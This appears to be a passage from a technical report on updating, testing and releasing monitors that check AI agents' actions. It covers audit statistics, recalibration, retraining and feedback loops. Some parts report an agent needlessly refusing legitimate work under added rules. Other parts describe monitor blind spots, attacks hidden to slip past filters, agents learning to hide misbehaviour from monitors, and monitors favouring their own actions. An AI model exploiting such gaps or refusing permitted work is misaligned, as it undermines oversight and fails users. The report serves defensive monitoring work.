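For an agent monitor, the fast classifier would learn from reviewers' recent verdicts on flagged actions, and the slow one from older actions. Pooling the two sets of data would probably leave the verdicts with little influence here too. In the running example, the 600 reviewed flags would be about 0.6% of a training set that also included the 98,000 unflagged actions.

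But the gain might be smaller than in card fraud. The bank cared only about the 100 riskiest cards each day, while the monitor in the example flags 2% of all actions, so it must rank many more of them well. The feedback classifier was the worst at ranking the full set of payments. In the 2014–15 data, it ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the averaged system and 96% for the classifier trained on every recent label.

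The slow labels are also worse for agents than for card fraud, because users get no equivalent of a card statement. An engineer could reasonably train the slow classifier on old audits, confirmed incidents and unflagged actions assumed to be safe, but should leave out flagged actions that were cleared without review, however old they are.

### Whether old evidence still applies

Audited actions have good labels, but those labels describe past behavior. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) asks how recent a bank's audits must be before it lets a model approve or block payments without a person. An operator of agents faces the same question when deciding whether to let unflagged actions run or let a second check clear flags by itself.

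Deng begins with a proof that old evidence alone can't guarantee anything about today's risk. The proof compares two possible worlds in which the bank's records are identical up to today, with the same payments, scores, audits and labels. Every payment that the model approves today is genuine in the first world and fraudulent in the second. Today's labels have not arrived, so the bank cannot tell which world it is in and makes the same decision in both. Any rule meant to guarantee that today's risk stays below 2% therefore fails in the second world. To guarantee anything about today, the bank has to assume a limit on how much the risk has changed since the audits.

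Deng's framework makes that assumption explicit. The bank may automate a decision only if

statistical upper limit + L × mean age of the labels ≤ risk limit

The statistical upper limit is the highest error rate that is still plausible given the audits. L is the most that the bank believes the risk can rise per day, and the bank has to choose it before looking at the audit results. The second term is thus a charge for age. If n audits contain k errors, the upper limit is the largest p for which

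n × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ)

where q = k/n is the observed error rate and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits of low-scoring online payments found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the risk limit of 2%, so the model could approve such payments automatically. The upper limit is well above 1.28% because Deng tests up to 40 score thresholds for each action, repeats the tests every day and wants 95% confidence that all the approvals are right.

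This example set L to zero, although the labels were 15.2 days old on average. The remaining margin was 2 − 1.906 = 0.094 percentage points. The approval therefore holds only if the bank assumes that the fraud rate can rise by no more than 0.094/15.2, or about 0.006 points a day, which is a demanding assumption.

### How many audits a risk limit requires

An operator needs the fewest audits when they find no errors. Solving the earlier bound for such an audit gives the minimum number, where α is the risk limit and ρ is the part of it reserved for change since the audits:

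n = ln δ / ln(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up

For a single test at 95% confidence with a risk limit of 0.1% and nothing reserved for change, the minimum is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 audits. If the operator reserves half of the limit for change, the audits have to show a rate below 0.05%, so the minimum doubles to 5,990. If it reserves the whole limit, no number of audits is enough.

An operator whose true rate is just below the limit will usually fail this test. The unflagged actions in the running example have a violation rate of 0.08%, which meets a 0.1% limit, but a random audit of 2,995 of them would find no violations only about one time in twelve. If the audit found one violation, the operator would need to audit about 4,740 actions in total by the standard exact calculation, and more by Deng's formula.

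Auditing over a longer period supplies more labels but makes them older. If labels arrive after d days and the operator uses W days of audits, their mean age is

d + (W − 1)/2

Suppose an operator audits 100 random actions a day, receives the labels after seven days, and finds no violations. The operator also assumes the violation rate can rise by at most 0.001 percentage points a day. The last three columns show percentages of actions.

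| Days of audits | Audits | Upper limit | Charge for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.0998 | 0.0215 | 0.1213 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 0.0499 | 0.0365 | 0.0864 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 0.0333 | 0.0515 | 0.0848 |
| 180 | 18,000 | 0.0166 | 0.0965 | 0.1131 |

With a risk limit of 0.1%, 60 or 90 days of audits would be acceptable, but a month has too few audits and half a year includes audits that are too old. The operator has to choose the period in advance, because trying several and keeping the one that passes would make the stated confidence too high.

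### Results with different delays and audit rates

Deng tested the framework on three sets of real transactions, with simulated audits and delays. With 10% of card payments audited, the evidence was good enough to automate 25.4% of decisions when labels arrived immediately, 12.1% when they arrived three hours late, and 2.9% when they arrived seven hours late. A few hours made such a large difference because the card dataset covers only two days and the risk limit was a strict 0.1%. With 20% of Bitcoin transactions audited, a delay of seven time steps cut the share of automated decisions from 75.3% to 42.4%.

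For online payments with a three-day delay, raising the audit rate reduced human review only at first. People had to review 27.0% of all payments at an audit rate of 5%, because the evidence supported too little automation, and 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%. The share then rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%, as the audits took up more of the reviewers' time.

The assumed rate of change had an even larger effect. The table shows the share of decisions that the framework allowed the model to make.

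| Assumed maximum rise per period, as a share of the risk limit | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for Bitcoin, so the columns can't be compared directly. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, 99.2% of decisions stayed automated even in the last row, because the audited risk was far below the limit. So no single assumed rate can serve as a general signal to return to manual review.

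Choosing L too low is dangerous. Deng simulated cases in which the true risk was 5% above the limit. The bank wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of trials when it made no allowance for change that had really happened, up to 61% when it made half the correct allowance, and at most 4% when it made the correct allowance. An allowance one and a half times the correct size almost eliminated the mistake, but the chance of approving a truly safe case fell from 29.5% to 1.2%.

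L may be hard to choose even with past data. Deng tried to bound the change between neighbouring periods using the earlier part of each dataset, but there were so few audits per period that the typical bound was 8 to 16 times the whole risk limit. The framework makes a hidden assumption explicit, but someone still has to justify it.

A steady daily rise may be the wrong assumption for agents. A fraud rate can drift from week to week, but an agent can change overnight when its developer releases a new model or an operator gives it access to another system. It would be safer to restart the audit count after each major change and allow for the age of labels only between changes. At 100 audits a day, the 2,995 audits needed for a 0.1% limit take 30 days, and a seven-day label delay brings the wait to 37 days, so an operator that changes its agent every month would never meet that limit. A 0.5%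 limit needs only 598 clean audits with no allowance for drift, which takes about 13 days including the label delay, or about a week if reviewers return their verdicts within a day.

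## Updating the monitor and testing the update

An engineer with labelled records can change the monitor in at least five ways. The table starts with the change that needs the fewest labels and can do the least damage. The label counts are rough because they depend on how rare violations are among the reviewed actions.

| Update | Labels needed to make and test it | Errors it can repair | What it can break |
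|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | About a hundred near the threshold | Too many misses or too many false alarms overall | Trades one kind of error for the other; easy to reverse |
| Refit the map from score to probability | A few hundred across all scores | Scores that are consistently too high or too low | Little, if the engineer resets the threshold to match |
| Edit the written rules | A few clear errors, plus several hundred test cases | A missing or badly worded rule | Any action that seems to fall under the new wording |
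| Add worked cases to the prompt | Dozens of examples, plus the same test | Distinctions that are hard to state as a rule | Actions that merely resemble an example |
| Retrain the monitor | Thousands, plus the same test | Broad blind spots and poor ranking | Any decision, including ones that used to be right |

Moving the threshold or refitting the scores cannot change which of two actions the monitor scores as more dangerous. If it gives a routine push 0.7 and a destructive one 0.6, every threshold that flags the destructive push also flags the routine one. Only new rules, examples or training can fix that. None of the five updates helps when the monitor's input leaves out a necessary fact, such as whether the agent found the name "job abc123" in a query result or made it up. The engineer then has to change the input. It is worth reading a few dozen errors and sorting them by cause before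 choosing an update.

### Recalibrating the score

If a monitor is calibrated, 30% of the actions it scores at 0.3 are violations. Raw scores from language models are often miscalibrated. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that scored 2,904 coding-agent trajectories for severity, and found that the models had different systematic biases. An engineer who changes the model behind a monitor should therefore recalibrate the scores, even if the prompt stays the same.

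Logistic fitting uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If s is the raw score, the new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(s/(1 − s))))

Changing a moves all the scores up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. With y = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the engineer chooses the a and b that maximise

sum of w × [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where w is the record's weight.

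Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability of a violation never falls as the score rises. It sorts the observed violation rates from lowest to highest score. Wherever a rate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their weighted average rate.

The 600 reviewed flags in the running example illustrate this. The 450 top-scoring flags still have a weight of 1 each, and the 150 randomly drawn flags have a weight of 9 each. The division into score bands is invented.

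| Score | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight | Estimated rate | After isotonic fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 2 | 9 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 3 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 300 | 33 | 1 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The two middle bands are out of order, so the method merges them. Their combined rate is (2 × 9 + 3 × 1) / (50 × 9 + 150 × 1) = 21/600, or 3.5%. Without the weights it would be 5/200, or 2.5%.

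Isotonic fitting can follow any rising curve, but with only 39 violations, some of its steps may be due to chance. Logistic fitting is probably safer with so few violations, if its curve has roughly the right shape. This table covers only flagged actions that the second check cleared. The actions it blocked are more often violations at the same score, so a calibration map for the monitor itself must also include the blocked actions and the random audit of unflagged ones.

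### Correcting for a different violation rate

Training sets usually contain a larger share of violations than real traffic does, because engineers keep every violation but only some of the harmless actions. Suppose an engineer trains a monitor on all 200 violations in the running example and a random 2,300 of the 99,800 other actions. Violations make up 8% of this training set but only 0.2% of real traffic.

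In the training set, a calibrated score of 0.5 means one violation for every harmless action. But each harmless action in training stands for about 43 in real use (99,800/2,300). The real probability is therefore about 1 in 44, or 2.3%. In general, where odds are p/(1 − p),

real odds = odds from the score × (real odds of a violation / training odds of a violation)

For a score of 0.5, this gives 1 × (0.002/0.998) / (0.08/0.92) = 0.023, which is again a probability of about 2.3%.

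An engineer could instead rebalance the training data, but Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that this has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. Correcting the probabilities afterwards is also easier to check.

The correction assumes that the harmless actions in the training set are typical of harmless actions in general, which is false if reviewers chose cases by score. The 600 reviewed flags above contain about 6.4% violations on average, while all 1,800 cleared flags contain 3.3%. Using the formula to correct for this difference would change the rate for the top 450 flags from 8% to 4.2%, and the rate for the rest from 1.8% to 0.9%. Both original rates were right, since reviewers had read all of the first group and a random sample of the second. The resulting rates imply 31 violations among the 1,800 flags, when there are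 60.

The sample has too many violations because it has too many high-scoring actions, but the formula wrongly lowers the violation rate at every score. Weights correct the excess of high-scoring actions by restoring each group to its proper size.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose an action has probability p of being a violation. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

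p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this formula and credits the reasoning to Elkan. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An action that the monitor trained on 8% violations scores at 0.5 would be just above this threshold, because its real probability of being a violation is 2.3%.

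The formula needs real probabilities. If the engineer applied the 2% threshold to that monitor's uncorrected scores, the monitor would flag actions with as little as a 1 in 2,200 chance of being violations.

In the running example, lowering the monitor's threshold would add 8,000 flags, of which 60 (0.75%) would be violations. This is well below the 2% required to justify the change. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, catching 60 more violations would justify 3,000 false alarms, but the change would add 7,940. The extra flags could be worthwhile if a second check cleared most of them without bothering anyone. Each false alarm might then count only 0.1 as much, which would lower the required rate to 0.2%.

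Penalties also differ between actions. Turan set the penalty for a miss at 50 for actions that an agent should never take and 5 for those that only need approval. The formula gives thresholds of about 2% for the first kind and 17% for the second.

When Turan tried every threshold on the 125 test actions, sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest total penalty for errors. This is partly because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. In ordinary traffic, the same penalties can favour the opposite policy. In the running example of 100,000 actions, flagging everything would give a penalty of 99,800, and flagging nothing would give 10,000. The existing monitor does better than both, with a penalty of 5,880 from 1,880 false alarms and 80 misses.

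### Rewriting rules and adding examples

Some errors have a simple cause that a new rule can fix. By default, auto mode's classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, so it may block uploads to a company's own storage. Anthropic lets users list trusted destinations, add exceptions, and change the more than twenty default block rules, but it keeps the instructions for interpreting actions and consent fixed.

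No published study seems to have updated a monitor of agents' actions using records of its own flags, then tested the new version on later real actions. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI tracks for Auto-review in production, including user overrides and the commands that most often need review, but they report no update based on these records. The closest studies from 2026 update filters for text, use simulated feedback, or give the new rules to the agent itself.

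*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Uber edit the rules of a filter that checks messages to and from customer-facing agents, but not the agents' tool calls. A program groups reviewed errors and proposes new wording for the rules, and the engineers test the proposal on separate cases. The program can't change labels or approve its own proposals.

Pal and colleagues tested two successive revisions of a message filter on a mostly synthetic benchmark. The share of bad messages that the filter let through fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%. But each version ran on a different third of the benchmark, so part of the gain could have come from easier cases. The second revision also raised the share of good messages that the filter blocked, from 2.7% to 3.9%.

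In another test, they added a list of forbidden requests to a revised list of permitted ones. The filter let through 27 fewer of 996 bad messages but blocked 46 more of 1,004 good ones. Pal and colleagues saw no improvement, because accuracy fell by one percentage point. The verdict depends on the costs and on how common bad messages are:

| How to judge the added list | Benefit | Cost | Better? |
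|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts equally, half of messages are bad | 27 | 46 | No |
| A miss costs 50, half of messages are bad | 1,350 | 46 | Yes |
| A miss costs 50, 0.2% of 10,000 messages are bad | 27 | 457 | No |

Rules about consent are especially hard to write. Anthropic tried to correct auto mode's misreading of consent by editing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. In some of these misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic did not publish the versions it tried, but one likely difficulty is that stricter wording also blocks actions that users have properly authorised.

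*StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to check each tool call before it runs, supports this explanation. The researchers read all 575 of the guard's errors on their benchmarks. In most of the 307 false alarms, the guard was overcautious, giving too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context and too little to the user's authorisation. The 268 misses were more varied. The researchers suggest training on more safe examples in which the authorisation is explicit.

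Worked examples in a prompt could show the same distinction. The most useful are probably pairs, such as the same force-push with and without the user's specific approval.

A wrong label does more damage in a general rule than in a single stored example. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) simulated users reporting a guardrail's mistakes and deliberately reversed some of the reported labels. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing.

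| What the guardrail received | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules drawn from past cases | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules helped most when the labels were right, because one report could improve many decisions. With 20% of labels reversed, they did slightly worse than stored cases. Kim and colleagues' method adds narrower rules where similar cases have different labels, and it uses a general rule only after enough evidence supports it. If s later cases support a rule and c contradict it, the method estimates the rule's reliability as a low percentile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. At the 5th percentile, a rule with one supporting case and no contradicting cases gets a reliability of 22%,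 while a rule with 20 supporting cases and no contradicting cases gets 87%.

### Retraining

Retraining can fix errors that no short rule would cover, but it can also change any of the monitor's other decisions. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains a text filter when it fails on live traffic. Staff confirm the new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate roughly 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half safe. For a new harmful topic, the safe texts cover the same topic so that the filter does not learn to block the whole topic.

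Training only on the old filter's mistakes and uncertain cases gave F1 scores of 90.1 and 89.4 out of 100 on two threats, compared with 98.6 and 98.4 when the training set also included some texts that the filter had found easy. A monitor retrained only on its false alarms and misses could also perform worse, so engineers should include ordinary actions that it already judged correctly.

In each round, Sangfor retrains the original base model on all the data kept from earlier rounds, so a failed version doesn't affect later ones. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. In two months, the process handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

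The filter screens single requests and replies, so these results may not carry over to an agent's long sequence of actions. It is usually clear from a text alone whether it promotes gambling, but whether a deletion is acceptable may depend on something the user said an hour earlier.

### Testing both monitors on the same actions

The test set needs to resemble the actions the new monitor will check. Engineers should train on older records and test on newer ones, since the monitor will always check actions that come after its training. They should also put all records from one task in either the training set or the test set, not both. Uber does this with related conversations, near-copies and messages from the same attack campaign.

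Some test cases should stay unused until the final check. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts on 52 dangerous actions, and each prompt has a true miss rate of 17%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would typically miss only 4 actions and appear to have a miss rate of 8%. Real prompts share many errors, so the underestimate would be smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on unused cases avoids it.

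The engineer then runs the old and new monitors on the same saved actions. When the monitors agree on an action, both are right or both are wrong, so reviewers can compare them by reading only the disagreements, or a random sample. The reviewers shouldn't know which monitor flagged which action. To estimate the new monitor's recall, they must also review some actions the monitors agree on, since both may have missed the same violation.

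Dai and Wang (2026) made this kind of paired comparison in *AgentGuard*. They turned 461 faulty runs by coding agents into 15 rules, gave the rules to an agent, and tested it on 100 tasks that had not been used to write the rules. Each task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| | Faulty with the rules | Not faulty with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty without the rules | 33 tasks | 41 tasks |
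| Not faulty without the rules | 3 tasks | 23 tasks |

The rules fixed 41 tasks and broke 3, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, and in none without them. The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements.

Engineers should read every case that the old monitor caught and the new one misses. An update can reduce the total number of misses but introduce much more serious ones, for instance if the new monitor catches five more careless package installations but misses an agent deleting a production database. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so it helps to run the new monitor several times on each new miss before attributing the miss to the update.

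If a new prompt causes the misses, the engineer can restore parts of the old prompt one at a time. In a similar experiment, Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) divided a prompt of about 281 lines into 15 components and tested changes to them on 1,094 trajectories.

### How little 52 cases can show

Anthropic's figure of 17% for auto mode's misses comes from 52 real dangerous actions, so the classifier missed about 9. The Wilson interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit this result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

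[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, based on 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions, runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the 0.4% false-alarm rate, based on 10,000 ordinary actions, runs from roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore knows much more precisely how often auto mode blocks a harmless action than how often it lets a dangerous one through.

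*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small yes-or-no tests. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), can be badly wrong with fewer than a few hundred cases, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). If a monitor missed none of the 52 actions, the familiar formula would give a range of 0% to 0% for its miss rate, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 6.9%.

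A set this small can also make a real improvement hard to detect. Suppose a new version catches 5 of the 9 missed actions but misses 1 that the old version caught, so misses fall from 9 to 5. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur 22% of the time. Anthropic would need about 600 real dangerous actions to measure a miss rate near 17% to within 3 percentage points.

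The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set may lack subtle violations that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast first stage, so that stage's true miss rate may be higher than the measured 6.6%.

### The Apollo retest

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research is the clearest published example of updating a monitor of agents' actions and testing it on withheld cases. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations, and withheld another set for testing. Anthropic then changed the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected.

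Apollo retested the classifier on the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the classifier also missed 12% of the withheld attacks before the update, it missed 120 in every 1,000. After the update, it would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 it used to catch, for a total of about 78 misses. The overall miss rate alone wouldn't show the 18 new misses, so it's useful that Anthropic reported them.

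The results on the withheld attacks are good evidence that the classifier did more than memorise the shared ones. The drop from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence, because it includes attacks that Anthropic studied while making the changes. Anthropic's article also doesn't give false-alarm rates from before and after the update, so the drop could come from the classifier simply blocking more.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented its recommendations. It lists several questions that monitor developers still have to settle, including what counts as authorisation and how much information a monitor should receive. More context can help a monitor judge an action, but it costs more, takes longer to process and gives attackers more places to hide instructions.

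### Releasing the new version

An update that passes these tests can still fail in use. Uber first runs a new version on a sample of live traffic without letting it decide anything, then lets it block messages in a small share of that traffic. If the results get worse, engineers restore the previous version, which they have kept unchanged. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also recommends adding past incidents to a permanent test set, so that later updates don't bring back old failures.

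Developers should set the criteria for release before anyone sees the results. Sangfor releases a retrained filter only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. In the remaining cases, it runs another round of training.

Sangfor measures each drop against the version currently in use, so a fixed limit per update can miss a gradual decline. A filter could lose 4 points on the same old threat in each of five updates, pass every time, and end up 20 points worse. Sangfor's published scores show no such decline on the earlier threats, but an operator can guard against one by also comparing each new version's score with the best score of any earlier version.

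## Detecting and preventing feedback loops

Each new monitor influences which actions reviewers see and which actions run, so it changes the records that engineers will use to build the next one. Because of this feedback loop, a monitor can get worse over several updates even though each update looks like an improvement.

### Retraining only on what the monitor flagged

Suppose again that half of the 200 violations in the running example are conspicuous and half are subtle, and that the monitor flags 95 of the conspicuous ones and 25 of the subtle ones. Reviewers label the flagged actions, and engineers assume that every unflagged action is safe. Only 80 of the 98,000 assumed labels are wrong, but 75 of them belong to subtle violations. The next monitor therefore learns to treat such actions as mostly harmless and flags fewer of them, so even fewer get a correct label in the following round.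 The figures for versions 2 and 3 below are invented.

| Monitor | Flags | Conspicuous violations caught | Subtle violations caught | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2,000 | 95 | 25 | 6.0% | 80 |
| Version 2 | 1,000 | 95 | 10 | 10.5% | 95 |
| Version 3 | 800 | 95 | 3 | 12.3% | 102 |

Reviewers who read only flagged actions would see precision double and would not see the extra misses.

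Leaving unflagged actions out of training, as in Stripe's case with blocked payments, can also mislead. In card-fraud experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a classifier trained only on investigators' feedback produced better alerts than one trained on every recent label, but it was much worse at ranking payments as a whole. A bank that looked only at its alerts would have preferred the classifier trained on feedback.

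An automatic search for missed cases can have the same weakness. Ming and colleagues criticise an earlier system that used a second classifier to find gaps in a text filter, because it would never find an attack that both the filter and the second classifier missed.

### How reviews drift towards one kind of action

A feedback loop can also distort how an organisation divides its reviewers' time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries enter the records, so the software sends them back to the same areas.

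Suppose that 1% of agents' package installations and 1% of their file deletions are violations. Reviewers start by reading 600 installations and 400 deletions a week, so on average they find 6 violations among the installations and 4 among the deletions. The table uses these averages to show three ways to divide the next 1,000 reviews.

| Rule for dividing reviews | Installations | Deletions | Effect on the imbalance |
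|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to violations found (6 to 4) | 600 | 400 | Stays the same |
| Everything to the kind with more violations found | 1,000 | 0 | Becomes total |
| In proportion to the violation rate (1% to 1%) | 500 | 500 | Disappears |

Under the first rule, the imbalance stays the same only on average. Suppose the organisation keeps running totals that start at 6 and 4, and chooses the kind of action for each review at random in proportion to them. The share of reviews going to installations eventually settles at a random value from the Beta(6, 4) distribution, by a result that Ensign and colleagues use. The final share is 60% on average, but it has a 95% chance of falling between 30% and 86%. It would not reflect any difference in violation rates, which are equal.

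If the rates differ even slightly, the first rule eventually sends everything to one side. Ensign and colleagues prove that with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the police end up only in the area with the 11% rate. In their simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, the model came to send all the police to the busier area, where a split based on the estimated crime rates would have sent 56.7% of them.

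Dividing the number of problems found in a kind of action by the number of times it was reviewed removes the advantage of being reviewed more often. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same effect in predictive policing by discarding records. If the police visit an area 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the incidents they discover there. In their simulations, including crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. Staff reports could similarly help with agents, provided that the monitor's alerts do not prompt those reports.

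Allocating reviews by violation rate still requires a minimum number of reviews for each kind of action. Even with 500 reviews, there is a 0.7% chance each week of finding no violations. The measured rate would then be zero, so the next allocation would include no reviews of that kind of action, and no later review could correct the error.

### Reviewers who defer to the flag

A reviewer who sees a high score from the monitor may be more inclined to call the action a violation. That label enters the training data, the next monitor gives similar actions an even higher score, and the next reviewer has more reason to agree.

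Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of deference with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Some saw a language model's suggested labels and others did not. The researchers treated the majority label from five annotators as correct and scored the model against it. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had.

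Suggested labels did not save annotators time, but annotators felt more confident with them. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, unanimous agreement with those labels rose from 8% to 38%. So if reviewers have all seen the same score, high agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

These annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, but experts defer too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

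Even mild deference to the flags would corrupt the labels in the running example, because 1,880 of the 2,000 flagged actions are false alarms. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in ten of these, they would record 188 false violations along with the 120 real ones. Reported precision would be 15.4% instead of 6%, and 61% of the "violations" in the training data would be harmless actions. Reviewers who defer to the second check's clearance would instead label real violations safe.

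### Approvals that become standing permissions

Suppose a user approves a harmless Python script and then creates a rule that allows every Python command. In manual mode, Claude Code runs later Python commands without asking. Those commands produce no flags or labels, so an engineer has no record of a reviewer judging any of them to be a violation. The number of prompts falls, which may look like a fall in risky behaviour.

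Such rules are common. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

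Auto mode interrupts part of this loop. It ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because they would let commands skip the classifier, but it still applies narrower rules before the classifier runs. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. The same command can therefore have a classifier verdict one day and none the next, and an analyst who did not record the mode might mistake the missing verdict for a change in the agent.

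### Labels from a related model

A model that grades transcripts may share the monitor's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

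Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that question difficulty explains little of it. Using a grader from another company should therefore help somewhat, but it does not make the grader's errors independent.

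Suppose a grader catches 70% of violations overall but only 40% of those the monitor missed. If it reads all the unflagged actions in the running example and raises no false alarms, it finds 32 of the 80 misses. The monitor's recall would appear to be 120/152, or 79%, when it is really 60%. The other 48 violations would enter the next training set labeled as safe, and those labels would seem to have been independently confirmed.

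A model can also be lenient towards its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action in two settings, either presented by the user in a new conversation or shown as something the model had just done. The models often rated the action more favourably when it appeared to be their own. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of planted instructions in this setting. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. An operator can avoid much of this bias by sending each action to the monitor or grader in a new conversation.

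### When agents, users and attackers adapt

Some feedback loops arise because the people and programs being monitored change their behavior in response to the monitor. Users who tire of interruptions may turn the checks off. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing permission checks entirely before the company adopted auto mode. A stricter monitor could therefore record fewer violations because users have moved risky work to where it isn't monitored.

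Attackers change their methods to get past a filter, so each successful update makes the latest attacks less useful and encourages new ones. Ming and colleagues describe attacks that hide familiar harmful requests in classical Chinese, role play or mathematical symbols. They also describe new kinds of harmful content in ordinary language, which gives the filter no unusual wording to detect.

Training an agent against its monitor can teach the agent to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

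### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a framework for studying models that change the data they predict. An engineer deploys a model, its deployment changes the data, and the engineer retrains on the new data. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Retraining is certain to settle at a single stable model if the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions and

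ε × β / γ < 1

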